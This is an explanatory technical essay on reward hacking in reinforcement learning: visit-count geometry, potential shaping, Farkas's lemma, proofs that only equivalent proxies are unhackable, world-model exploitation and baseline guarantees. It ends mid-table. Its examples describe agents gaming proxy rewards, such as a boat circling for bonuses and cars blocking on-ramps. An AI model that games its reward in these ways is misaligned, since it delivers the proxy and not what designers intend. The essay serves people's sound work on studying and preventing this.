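# When improving a proxy reward cannot reduce true value

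## Policies as points and rewards as directions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting its behaviour to raise the scores. The scores come from a reward function, which a designer writes by hand or fits to human feedback. The true reward R, which represents what the designer cares about, is usually too complicated to write down in full, so training uses a proxy reward P instead. The proxy and the true reward can rise together for a while and then diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies reward hacking, the wider failure in which optimising a proxy leads to poor true reward. One of its examples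 is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

Some improvements in a proxy are harmless. A designer who knew which changes of behaviour raise P without lowering R could restrict training to them. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, finding these changes is a geometry problem in which each policy is a point, each reward is a direction, and each change of behaviour is an arrow between two points.

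### From policies to visit counts

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the next state is s′ with probability T(s′|s,a), which depends on s and a and on nothing earlier. A distribution μ fixes where the agent starts. A reward function attaches a number R(s,a) to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of a reward for every step of delay. (Some papers let the reward depend on the next state as well. Averaging over the next state turns such a reward into an R(s,a) and leaves every policy's return unchanged.)

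A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The discounted return of one run is R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, and the value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return. The true reward and the proxy share the same environment and policies, and differ only in the numbers they assign to state-action pairs.

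The visit count η(s,a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts only γᵗ:

η(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The numbers for all state-action pairs form a vector η with |S||A| entries, which many papers call the occupancy measure. The agent visits exactly one pair at each step, so the entries always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

Visit counts are useful because they make value linear. The value of a policy is a sum over steps of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t, and that expected reward is itself a sum over pairs of R(s,a) times the probability of the pair at step t. Swapping the two sums collects the probabilities into visit counts:

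J(π) = Σₛ Σₐ R(s,a) η(s,a) = R·η

The expression R·η is an inner product, computed by multiplying the matching entries of R and η and adding the results. The vector η captures all the complications of the environment (chance, delay, loops) and does not depend on the reward. The reward R is a list of weights on the entries of η.

A small environment from Skalse and colleagues makes this concrete. It has two states, here a left room and a right room, and two actions, "go left" and "go right", which always succeed. The agent starts in either room with probability ½, and γ = ½, so the visit counts add up to 2. An agent that always goes left spends half a visit, on average, in the right room (it starts there half the time) and the other one and a half in the left room. The four deterministic policies have these counts:

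| Policy | left room, go left | left room, go right | right room, go left | right room, go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The occupancy polytope

Most lists of non-negative numbers are not the visit counts of any policy, because an agent can only act in a room that it has started in or arrived at. The flow constraints express this, with one equation for each state s′:

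Σₐ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s′|s,a) η(s,a), and η(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side adds the starts in s′ to the arrivals there. Each arrival carries an extra factor γ because it comes one step after the action that caused it. Karwowski and colleagues, relying on Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, note that every policy's counts satisfy these constraints and that every solution of the constraints is the set of counts for some policy. Dividing η(s,a) by the total count for state s recovers the policy, except in states the agent never visits, where any behaviour will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constraints but scales every count by 1−γ so that the counts add up to 1.

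The set of all solutions is the occupancy polytope Ω, a flat-sided solid that generalises the polygon to more dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies. To prove this, Karwowski and colleagues start with a policy that randomises somewhere and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one also uses. From the first policy's count vector, they subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's count vector that leaves no entry negative. This reduces at least one positive entry to zero, so the remainder, once rescaled, is the count vector of a policy that randomises less. Repeating this step finitely many times expresses the original vector as a weighted average of the count vectors of deterministic policies.

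If the agent can reach every state, Ω has |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, because the |S||A| counts satisfy |S| independent equations. For the two rooms, Ω is therefore a two-dimensional figure in a four-dimensional space, and the counts for the two ways of changing rooms are enough to locate a policy on it. In those two coordinates, Ω is a kite with corners at (0, 0) for staying put, (½, 0) for always going right, (0, ½) for always going left and (1, 1) for always switching. One of the four counts is zero along each side. Policies that take every action with positive probability lie in the interior.

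Averaging two points of Ω differs from averaging the action probabilities of two policies. The point halfway between "always go left" and "always go right" has counts (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). An agent that stays in its current room three quarters of the time has these counts, and so does an agent that flips a coin once at the start and then sticks to one direction. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives an agent that flips a coin at every step, with counts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Value is linear along straight lines in Ω but generally not in the action probabilities.

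### The part of a reward that affects rankings

Suppose training moves the agent from a policy with counts η to one with counts η′. Write d = η′ − η for the difference. The change in true value is then R·d and the change in proxy value is P·d, so whether a change of policy helps or hurts depends only on d. Both η and η′ satisfy the flow constraints, and when one subtracts the two sets of equations the starting distribution μ cancels:

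Σₐ d(s′,a) = γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

The solutions form the direction space V, which has the same dimension as Ω and contains every direction in which policies can differ. Any reward R can be split into a part in V and a part perpendicular to V. The perpendicular part adds nothing to R·d for any direction d in V, so it does not affect how R ranks policies.

The perpendicular part has a familiar form. Each flow equation for d amounts to the statement that a certain vector is at right angles to V, and the combinations of those |S| vectors make up everything perpendicular to V. Give the equation for each state s the weight −Φ(s), add them up, and the result is a reward with entries

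γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The function Φ, called the potential, can assign any number to each state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a more direct argument that shaping is harmless. Along a run, the shaping terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1−γ) in all states.

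In the two-room environment, let Φ be 1 in the left room and 0 in the right room. The shaping reward, in the column order of the table above, is (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0). The individual entries of a reward are a poor guide to what it encourages. These entries penalize staying in the left room, penalize leaving it twice as much, and reward returning to it, but all four deterministic policies and every mixture of them earn exactly −0.5.

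Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number turn one into the other. If rewards may depend on the next state, they can also be redistributed among the possible next states, as long as their average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that whether two rewards agree in this way does not depend on the starting distribution μ. This is because μ drops out of the equations for V.

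Two rewards are equivalent when their parts in V point the same way, and a reward is trivial, meaning that all policies get the same value from it, when its part in V is zero. For non-trivial rewards, Karwowski and colleagues measure disagreement by the angle between the two parts, which is a natural measure. They mistakenly describe the projection as going onto the span of Ω, when it has to go onto V. The span has one more dimension than V, and with that projection, adding a constant to a reward would change the angle without changing any ranking.

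### Cones, dual cones and Pareto dominance

Any two policies can be compared on a single reward, where one has the higher value or they tie, but with several rewards a policy can be better on one and worse on another. Cones are the standard tool for comparing policies on several rewards.

A cone is a set of vectors that also contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. The cones used here are also convex, so they contain the sum of any two members. In the plane, such a cone is typically a wedge with its tip at the origin. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) draws the wedge between the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is about 37 degrees wide.

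The dual cone of a cone consists of all vectors whose inner product with every vector in the cone is zero or more, which means they make an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of them. For the wedge just described, the dual runs from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and is about 143 degrees wide. Widening a cone narrows its dual, because fewer vectors are within 90 degrees of everything in the cone.

A cone also gives a way of comparing points. Place its tip at a point y. Another point y′ beats y in the cone order when the difference y′ − y lies in the cone. If the difference lies neither in the cone nor in its mirror image through the tip, the two points are incomparable. Pareto dominance is the most common case. There the coordinates are scores, the cone in the plane is the upper-right quadrant, and moving into it lowers neither score. (Much of the optimisation literature, including Weuste and Stiglmayr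 (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, minimises costs, so there the preferred direction is down and to the left.)

For rewards P₁, …, Pₙ, the directions d with P₁·d ≥ 0, …, Pₙ·d ≥ 0 form a cone. A change of policy lies in this cone exactly when it lowers none of the n values. It is a Pareto improvement if it also raises at least one of them. Weuste and Stiglmayr use the same translation in general form. To compare two points under a cone with flat sides, they compute one number per side for each point and compare the numbers coordinate by coordinate, as in the Pareto case.

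Weuste and Stiglmayr require their ordering cones to be pointed, which means that a cone never contains both a non-zero vector and its opposite. But the cone built from a few rewards usually isn't pointed, because V tends to have many more dimensions than there are rewards on the list. Moving a policy along some directions, forwards or backwards, then leaves every listed reward unchanged. Policies that differ only along such a direction score the same on every listed reward, but they may score differently on a reward that isn't listed.

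### Farkas's lemma

Suppose a designer can check that a change of policy lowers none of P₁, …, Pₙ. When does it follow that the change does not lower R either? Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, settles this completely. Every d with Pᵢ·d ≥ 0 for all i also has R·d ≥ 0 exactly when R is a non-negative combination of the Pᵢ:

R = λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

If R is a non-negative combination of the Pᵢ, then for any direction d that lowers none of the Pᵢ, R·d is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so d does not lower R either. To prove the converse, note that the non-negative combinations of the Pᵢ form a cone. If R lies outside this cone, there is a flat surface through the origin, called a separating hyperplane, with the whole cone on one side (perhaps touching the surface) and R strictly on the other. The vector perpendicular to this surface, pointing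 towards the cone's side, has an inner product of zero or more with each Pᵢ and a negative inner product with R. Moving in that direction therefore lowers R without lowering any of the Pᵢ.

The earlier wedge, with proxies P₁ = (2, 1) and P₂ = (1, 2), gives an example of each case. The reward R = (1, 1) is one third of P₁ plus one third of P₂, so any policy change that lowers value under R also lowers it under at least one proxy. The reward R = (1, 0) lies outside the wedge, and moving a policy by d = (−1, 2) leaves its value under P₁ unchanged, raises it by 3 under P₂ and lowers it by 1 under R.

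For policies, d must lie in V, so the lemma applies to the projections of the rewards onto V. For the full rewards, this means that R must equal a non-negative combination of the Pᵢ plus a potential-shaping term (derived here from the lemma).

This condition covers every direction in V, which may be more than a designer needs. It is always sufficient, but it is necessary only if the policies the agent may end up with make enough directions available. From a policy in the interior of Ω, a small enough step in any direction in V stays inside Ω, but from a corner, many directions lead immediately out of Ω. If there are only finitely many policies, the designer has to check only the finitely many differences between them.

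### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Three digits, one for each room, describe a deterministic policy. Under (1, 0, 1), the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen but not the bedroom. Each room has a non-negative reward, and a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans. With rewards r = (1, 2, 3), the policy (1, 0, 1) has value 1 + 3 = 4.

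The eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube. A robot that randomises has some probability of cleaning each room, and those three probabilities, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), can be any point in or on the cube. The policy's value is r·x, a weighted sum of the cleaning probabilities.

Whether this cube is the occupancy polytope depends on how one models the task. Skalse and colleagues describe it as a single choice among eight options, which means one state and eight actions. Ω then has seven dimensions, because the robot can also correlate its choices, for example by cleaning the kitchen only on days when it skips the attic. These correlations never affect the value, so projecting Ω onto the cube loses no information about the value.

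A model also produces the cube directly if each of the three rooms is a state with two actions, clean and skip, and the robot cycles through the rooms in a fixed order from a random starting room. Then |S|(|A|−1) = 3, and Ω is a cube up to scale. A direction in V is a change in the three cleaning probabilities, and rᵢ is the reward for cleaning room i minus the reward for skipping it. A bonus for being in the kitchen, whether or not the robot cleans it, is potential shaping and cancels out of rᵢ.

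Suppose the designer knows only that no room has a negative reward. A change of policy is then certain to do no harm exactly when it lowers none of the three cleaning probabilities. This condition defines a cone order on the cube, known as Pareto dominance. Cleaning everything ranks highest, cleaning nothing ranks lowest, and (1, 1, 0) ranks above (1, 0, 0). But (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are incomparable, because the designer doesn't know whether the attic is worth more than the bedroom and kitchen together.

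## Testing one proxy when any policy may be learned

Before training starts, a designer with a single proxy P would like to know whether raising P could ever lower true value. Skalse and colleagues turned this question into a test on pairs of policies. They call P and R hackable, relative to a set of allowed policies, if the set contains two policies with visit counts η and η′ for which

P·η′ > P·η and R·η′ < R·η

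Moving from η to η′ raises proxy value and lowers true value. If the set contains no such pair, P and R are unhackable, and increasing proxy value never decreases true value, whatever path training takes.

Unhackability rules out only strict reversals, in which the proxy rises while true value falls. True value may still fall while the proxy stays level. The extreme case is a trivial proxy, which gives every allowed policy the same value. It is unhackable with respect to every true reward because no change of policy raises it, but it gives training no guidance and doesn't prevent drift toward policies with lower true value.

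The relation is symmetric, because swapping the names of the two policies turns the condition for P and R into the condition for R and P. This holds even though the designer trains on P and never on R. Skalse and colleagues considered breaking the symmetry by looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy keeps rising, but this changes nothing because the two policies in a hackable pair already form such a sequence.

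Unhackability is not transitive. Any reward R is unhackable with the trivial reward, and the trivial reward is unhackable with −R, but R and −R are hackable whenever R gives two policies different values. So if a designer simplifies a reward in stages, checking that each stage is unhackable with the one before doesn't show that the final proxy is unhackable with the original reward.

Equivalent rewards, which rank all allowed policies identically, are always unhackable. A designer would like a proxy between equivalence and triviality, one that scores some policies equally when the true reward ranks them differently but never reverses the true reward's ranking.

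### Why only equivalent proxies pass

Outside reinforcement learning, such proxies are easy to find. Rounding exam marks to the nearest ten creates ties between students but never puts a weaker student above a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, policies are compared by their expected reward, and a proxy that never reverses two outcomes can still reverse two averages. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line of positions, where the true reward is a bell curve and the proxy is a step function. Suppose positions A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0.4 and 0 and proxy rewards 1, 1 and 0. The proxy reverses no two positions. But an agent at B could also go to A or C with equal probability. This gamble has a higher expected true reward than staying (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower expected proxy reward (0.5 against 1). The proxy ranks the gamble below staying because it gives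 B the same reward as A.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. If the allowed policies include an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the allowed policies are equivalent on them. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set, so the theorem applies whenever training might produce any policy at all. (It also applies to the near-optimal policies and to the near-deterministic ones, which a later section takes up.)

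The paper's abstract states the result as "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", which leaves out equivalent pairs. "Constant" also has to mean that all policies have the same value, not that the reward's entries are all equal, as the shaping reward for the two rooms illustrates.

The theorem rules out the most natural way to write a proxy, which is to keep the important terms of the true reward and drop the rest. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for broad human values. To avoid hackability, a designer can change the true reward only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

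*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, can find an equivalent proxy under ideal conditions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) covers two standard models of human behaviour, the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximal causal entropy model, in which people favour better actions without always taking them. An algorithm based on either model is guaranteed to learn a reward that orders policies as the true reward does if the model describes the person exactly. Real people are unlikely to fit either model exactly.

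### A proof by mixing policies

The shortest proof of the theorem allows policies with memory, which Skalse and colleagues call non-stationary. The policies discussed so far are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. Suppose that P and R are unhackable and neither is trivial.

Some policy then maximises both rewards. To find one, take the policies with the highest proxy value and choose from them a policy π⁺ with the highest true value. Any policy outside this group has a lower proxy value than π⁺, so if it also had a higher true value, the two would form a hackable pair. The same reasoning gives a policy π⁻ that minimises both rewards.

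Let π_λ be the policy that chooses once, at the start, to follow π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its proxy value and true value both rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. For any policy π, there is therefore exactly one α for which π_α has the same proxy value as π, and exactly one β for which π_β has the same true value as π.

Suppose α is smaller than β, and let δ be halfway between them. Then π_δ has a higher proxy value than π but a lower true value, which contradicts the assumption that P and R are unhackable. If α is larger than β, exchanging the two rewards gives the same contradiction. So α equals β for every policy. Both values increase with this number, so P and R rank all policies identically.

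Skalse and colleagues do not extend this argument to stationary policies, because an agent following π_λ has to remember how the coin landed. The extension to the set of all stationary policies, derived here, uses the convexity of Ω. The visit counts of π_λ are a weighted average of two points of Ω, so some stationary policy has the same counts and can replace π_λ. The argument still requires the mixtures to be allowed policies, so it does not cover every smaller set to which Theorem 1 applies.

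### A proof by comparing directions

A second proof works with directions in V and shows where the harmful changes are. P and R now stand for the parts of the two rewards that lie in V. Both are non-zero because neither reward is trivial.

The directions that raise P fill one half of V, on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The directions that lower R fill another half. Two such halves overlap unless they are exact opposites, and they are exact opposites only when P and R point the same way. If R is not a positive multiple of P, some direction therefore raises P and lowers R. One such direction comes from scaling both rewards to length one and subtracting:

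d = P/|P| − R/|R|

If θ is the angle between P and R, then P·d = |P|(1 − cos θ) and R·d = −|R|(1 − cos θ). Whenever θ is not zero, cos θ is less than 1, so d raises the proxy and lowers true value.

The remaining step is to find two allowed policies whose visit counts differ by a multiple of d. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, because otherwise a small change could make a probability negative. Its visit counts therefore lie in the interior of Ω, where a small change in the counts gives a small change in the policy. A short enough step along d leads from one policy in the open set to another, and these two policies are a hackable pair. If P and R instead point the same way in V, they rank all policies identically, including those outside the open set.

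The published proof by Skalse and colleagues uses the same main idea. They take a policy in the open set and draw two surfaces through it, one of equal proxy value and one of equal true value. If the surfaces differ, some nearby policy has a higher value than the original policy on one measure and a lower value on the other.

The cleaning robot shows what such a direction looks like. Let the true reward be (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0), because the designer left out the kitchen. The formula gives d ≈ (0.13, 0.13, −0.58), which means cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. A simpler pair of policies also shows the conflict between the two rewards. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, is at (0.6, 0, 0). A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen is at (0.5, 0, 1). The attic-only robot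 scores higher on the proxy (0.6 versus 0.5) but lower on true value (0.6 versus 1.5).

Improving the proxy can reduce true value here only because the robot may randomise. Among the eight deterministic policies, any increase in the proxy adds at least one whole room, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one room, so true value never falls. A randomising robot, however, can gain a tenth of a room on the proxy while giving up the whole kitchen. The next section covers finite sets of policies, such as these eight.

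### A proof by gradients, which also covers wrong models of the environment

Both proofs above compare two rewards in one environment, where each policy has a single vector of visit counts. But a designer's model of the environment can also be wrong. Many agents train in a simulator or in a learned *world model*, which approximates the true transition probabilities T. Even with a perfect reward, the agent may favour policies that do well in the model but badly in reality.

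*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the pairwise test to this problem. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, some two policies have strictly opposite rankings under them. A case from one of the paper's proofs shows that a small error can be enough. An agent earns 1 at every step until it falls into a state with no reward and no way out. One action is safe, and the other leads to that state with probability, say, 1% per step. The world model swaps the two actions. With γ = 0.9, the true value of always taking the safe action is 10, and that of always taking the risky one is about 9.17. These values are reversed under the world model, even though none of its transition probabilities is off by more than 0.01.

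The proof by directions fails with two transition models, because each policy then has two vectors of visit counts, in two different polytopes, and no single difference d works for both. The paper therefore works with the action probabilities. Value is not linear in them, but it is a ratio of two polynomials in them. For a fixed policy, the value of each state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives |S| linear equations, whose coefficients depend linearly on the action probabilities. Solving them with determinants gives the ratio for J(π). Such a function has a gradient at every interior policy, and if the function is zero throughout a small region, it is zero everywhere.

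Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two value functions J₁ and J₂ at a policy in the open set. If both are non-zero and they point in different directions, then by the half-space argument used earlier, some small change in the action probabilities raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that change give two policies that J₁ and J₂ rank in opposite orders.

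The harder case is the one in which g₁ and g₂ point the same way throughout the open set, wherever both are non-zero. The paper shows in four steps that J₁ and J₂ must then be equivalent:

1. The expression |g₁|²|g₂|² − (g₁·g₂)² is zero exactly when the gradients lie along the same line. It is also a ratio of polynomials, so if it is zero on the open set, it is zero at every interior policy.
2. Neither gradient is ever zero at an interior policy. Each value function is linear and non-constant in its own visit counts, and those counts change smoothly and reversibly with the policy. The ratio between the gradients therefore never passes through zero, and it stays positive.
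3. Under either transition model, the interior policies with a given value of J₁ correspond to a flat slice through a convex polytope, so a path connects any two of them without leaving the slice. Along this path J₁ does not change, so the path always runs at right angles to g₁ and hence to g₂. J₂ does not change either. Policies that tie under J₁ therefore also tie under J₂, and because the gradients point the same way, J₂ rises whenever J₁ does.
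4. Continuity extends the result from the interior to all policies.

If the allowed policies include an open set, any two value functions that are non-trivial and not equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which the paper calls a value inversion. Theorem 1 is the special case in which only the reward differs. The argument doesn't depend on why the two value functions differ, so it also covers a proxy reward inside an imperfect simulator.

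Every exploitable pair of transition models can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose two policies have true visit counts η and η′, and the world model wrongly ranks η′ higher. The vector η′ − η, used as a proxy reward in the true environment, gives η′ a higher value than η by |η′ − η|², so it reproduces the world model's mistake.

The reverse construction, which replaces an error in the reward with an error in the transition model, can fail. Suppose both rewards depend only on the action, the true reward is positive only for action A, and the proxy is positive only for action B. The two rewards then rank the policy that always takes A and the policy that always takes B in opposite orders. An error in the transition model cannot reverse the ranking, because each policy's value under the true reward is the same whichever states the agent visits.

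### Never falling below a baseline

A designer may accept some reversals as long as training on P never leads to a policy worse than the one already in use. If that policy has visit counts η₀, only comparisons with η₀ matter, and every policy with a higher proxy value than η₀ must have at least as high a true value.

If η₀ has the highest possible proxy value, the guarantee holds trivially. Otherwise, it holds exactly when η₀ minimises R − cP over Ω for some number c ≥ 0 (derived here from Farkas's lemma).

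This condition is clearly sufficient. If η₀ minimises R − cP, then for every η in Ω

R·(η − η₀) ≥ c P·(η − η₀)

The true gain is at least c times the proxy gain, so true value can't fall when the proxy rises.

The condition is also necessary. The directions that lead from η₀ into Ω are the d in V with d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair that η₀ never visits, since a count of zero can only rise. If the guarantee holds, no such direction with P·d > 0 lowers R. The same is true if P·d = 0. Because η₀ is not proxy-optimal, some available direction e raises P. For any ε > 0, d + εe then raises P and so does not lower R. Letting ε shrink to zero shows that d does not lower R either.

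Farkas's lemma applies to the inequalities given by P and the unvisited pairs. It implies that, on V, R equals cP plus a non-negative combination of rewards that are each positive on one unvisited pair and zero elsewhere. Up to potential shaping, R − cP is therefore a bonus for visiting pairs that the baseline never visits. The baseline receives none of this bonus and no policy receives a negative amount, so η₀ minimises R − cP.

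In other words, a proxy is safe relative to a baseline if the baseline has none of the good things that the proxy leaves out, since training can't remove what isn't there.

In the cube, R − cP is (1 − c, 1 − c, 1). With c = 1 this is (0, 0, 1), and every policy that never cleans the kitchen minimises it. The baseline (0, 0, 0), a robot that does nothing, therefore passes. The baseline (0, 0, 1) fails for every c, because lowering the kitchen probability always lowers R − cP. Moving from (0, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0, 0) raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers true value from 1 to 0.5.

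For a given R, a single linear programme checks the guarantee by minimising R·η over the points η of Ω with P·η ≥ P·η₀. If the minimum is below R·η₀, the difference is the most true value that can be lost without the proxy value falling below the baseline's. The table gives the results for four baselines in the cube (derived here).

| Baseline | Proxy value | True value | Lowest true value at the same or higher proxy value | Guarantee |
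|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | holds |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | fails |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | fails |

The baseline test is weaker than the pairwise test only when the baseline leaves some state-action pairs unvisited. If η₀ lies in the interior of Ω, it visits every pair, so no unvisited pairs remain for a bonus. The condition then becomes R = cP on V, and unless R is trivial, only equivalent proxies pass. Many realistic baselines are like this. A neural network that ends in a softmax layer, as language models do, gives every action a positive probability, even if some are tiny.

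### Is the pairwise test too strict?

Every proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent fails the pairwise test, so the test can't distinguish a careful proxy from a careless one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition of reward hacking that, unlike unhackability, separates reasonable proxies from rewards such as −R, which nobody would regard as a proxy. They also want the definition to set a level of true value below which a policy counts as hacking, which unhackability does not do, because mediocre results are not necessarily a sign of hacking.

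The test also doesn't measure how much of V is dangerous. Among the directions that raise P, the share that lower R is θ/180, where θ is the angle between P and R in degrees (derived here, counting all directions equally). For the proxy without the kitchen, θ is about 35 degrees, so roughly one in five of the directions that raise P lowers R. At an angle of one degree, the share would be one in 180, and the pair would still be hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges the same weakness in its own definition, which counts small and rare reversals even though they are unlikely to matter much for safety.

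Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A complicated behaviour with low proxy value and high true value is enough to make a pair hackable, even though training on the proxy would almost never find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying because an agent might learn one early in training. That would lead the designer to trust the proxy, and true value could then fall as training continued.

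They keep the strict definition because they think nobody can predict the path of optimisation. Deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, its results vary a lot from run to run, and it often settles on policies that are not optimal even for the proxy. Behaviour can also change suddenly. They cite a simulated running robot that learned a cartwheeling motion and so far exceeded its earlier performance that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments in which true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), whose work they discuss, built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

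In the cube, a learner that moved from an interior policy straight along the proxy, in the direction (1, 1, 0), would raise true value at every step until it reached the edge of the cube. It could lower true value only if it also cleaned the kitchen less often, which the proxy neither rewards nor penalises. A designer who could count on the straight path would have no reason to fear this proxy, but one who knows nothing about the path can't rule out a loss of true value. So the disagreement is about which assumptions a designer may make about the optimiser, and the pairwise test is the right one for a designer who can make none. Failing the test is weak evidence of danger, though, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking.

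Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and call the proxy hackable if some proxy-optimal policy has a lower true value than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, a policy trained to maximise average speed made autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

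This criterion is easier to pass than the baseline guarantee because it considers only policies that fully maximise the proxy. Suppose the base policy in the cube is (0.5, 0, 1), which has a true value of 1.5. Every proxy-optimal policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, so its true value is at least 2 and the proxy is not hackable in this sense. The correlation condition also holds here, in the version of the task with one state per room. But training often stops short of the optimum, and stopping at (0.6, 0, 0) would raise the proxy while cutting true value to 0.6.

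The pairwise test can be narrowed further. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the original definition "particularly strict", applies that definition to a set of only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. A proof that the rewards are unhackable on this set doesn't cover the other policies that training might pass through before reaching the optimal one.

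Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to both approaches. A designer who knows that two rewards are hackable still does not know whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful. A policy that falls below a base policy need not be harmful, because the designer can choose a very good base policy. They also point out that a single reference policy provides no scale, so a policy that falls just short of it counts the same as a disastrous one.

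The paper's alternative uses two reference values. The *baseline value* is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences, such as a world whose state is drawn at random at every step. The further performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, which is harmful but not catastrophic. In the paper's grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 would lose about half of what made the starting situation good.

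The linear programme for the baseline guarantee answers part of this criticism, because it gives the size of the worst possible loss as well as a pass or a fail. It can use the no-agent baseline if doing nothing is one of the agent's possible policies. But that baseline is safe only if the agent could not undo anything valuable that the proxy omits. Marklund and colleagues expect the opposite, since people have usually spent a long time improving the world before an agent arrives. If the kitchen is already clean and the robot can make it dirty, doing nothing corresponds to (0, 0, 1) in the cube, and the guarantee fails.

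## Choosing among a finite set of policies

Theorem 1 applies when the allowed policies include every small variation on some policy, but often they don't. A designer may be choosing among a dozen finished policies, or a machine may be able to run only a few fixed programs. A finite set of policies has finitely many differences in visit counts, so a proxy can rank only finitely many pairs the wrong way round. Some proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward are then safe.

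### The cone of safe proxies

Suppose the allowed policies have visit counts η₁, …, η_N. List every difference d = ηⱼ − ηᵢ for which R·d > 0. These are the changes of policy that R counts as gains. A proxy P is unhackable with R exactly when it counts none of these gains as a loss:

P·d ≥ 0 for every d on the list

Pairs of policies that tie under R put no condition on P. Each condition confines P to one side of a flat surface through the origin, and together the conditions restrict P to a cone with flat sides, called a polyhedral cone. This cone is the dual of the cone that the gains generate (derived here). Adding a policy to the set can add gains but cannot remove any, so it can widen the cone they generate and narrow the cone of safe proxies.

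If R gives no two policies the same value, the designer can sort the N policies by true value and check only the N − 1 pairs of neighbours instead of every pair. This is enough because the difference between any two policies is the sum of the differences between neighbours from one to the other in the sorted list.

For the cleaning robot with true reward (1, 1, 1), the eight deterministic policies give ten distinct gains. The table lists these gains and the conditions they impose on a proxy (p₁, p₂, p₃).

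| Change of policy | Gains | Condition on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean one more room | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | no weight is negative |
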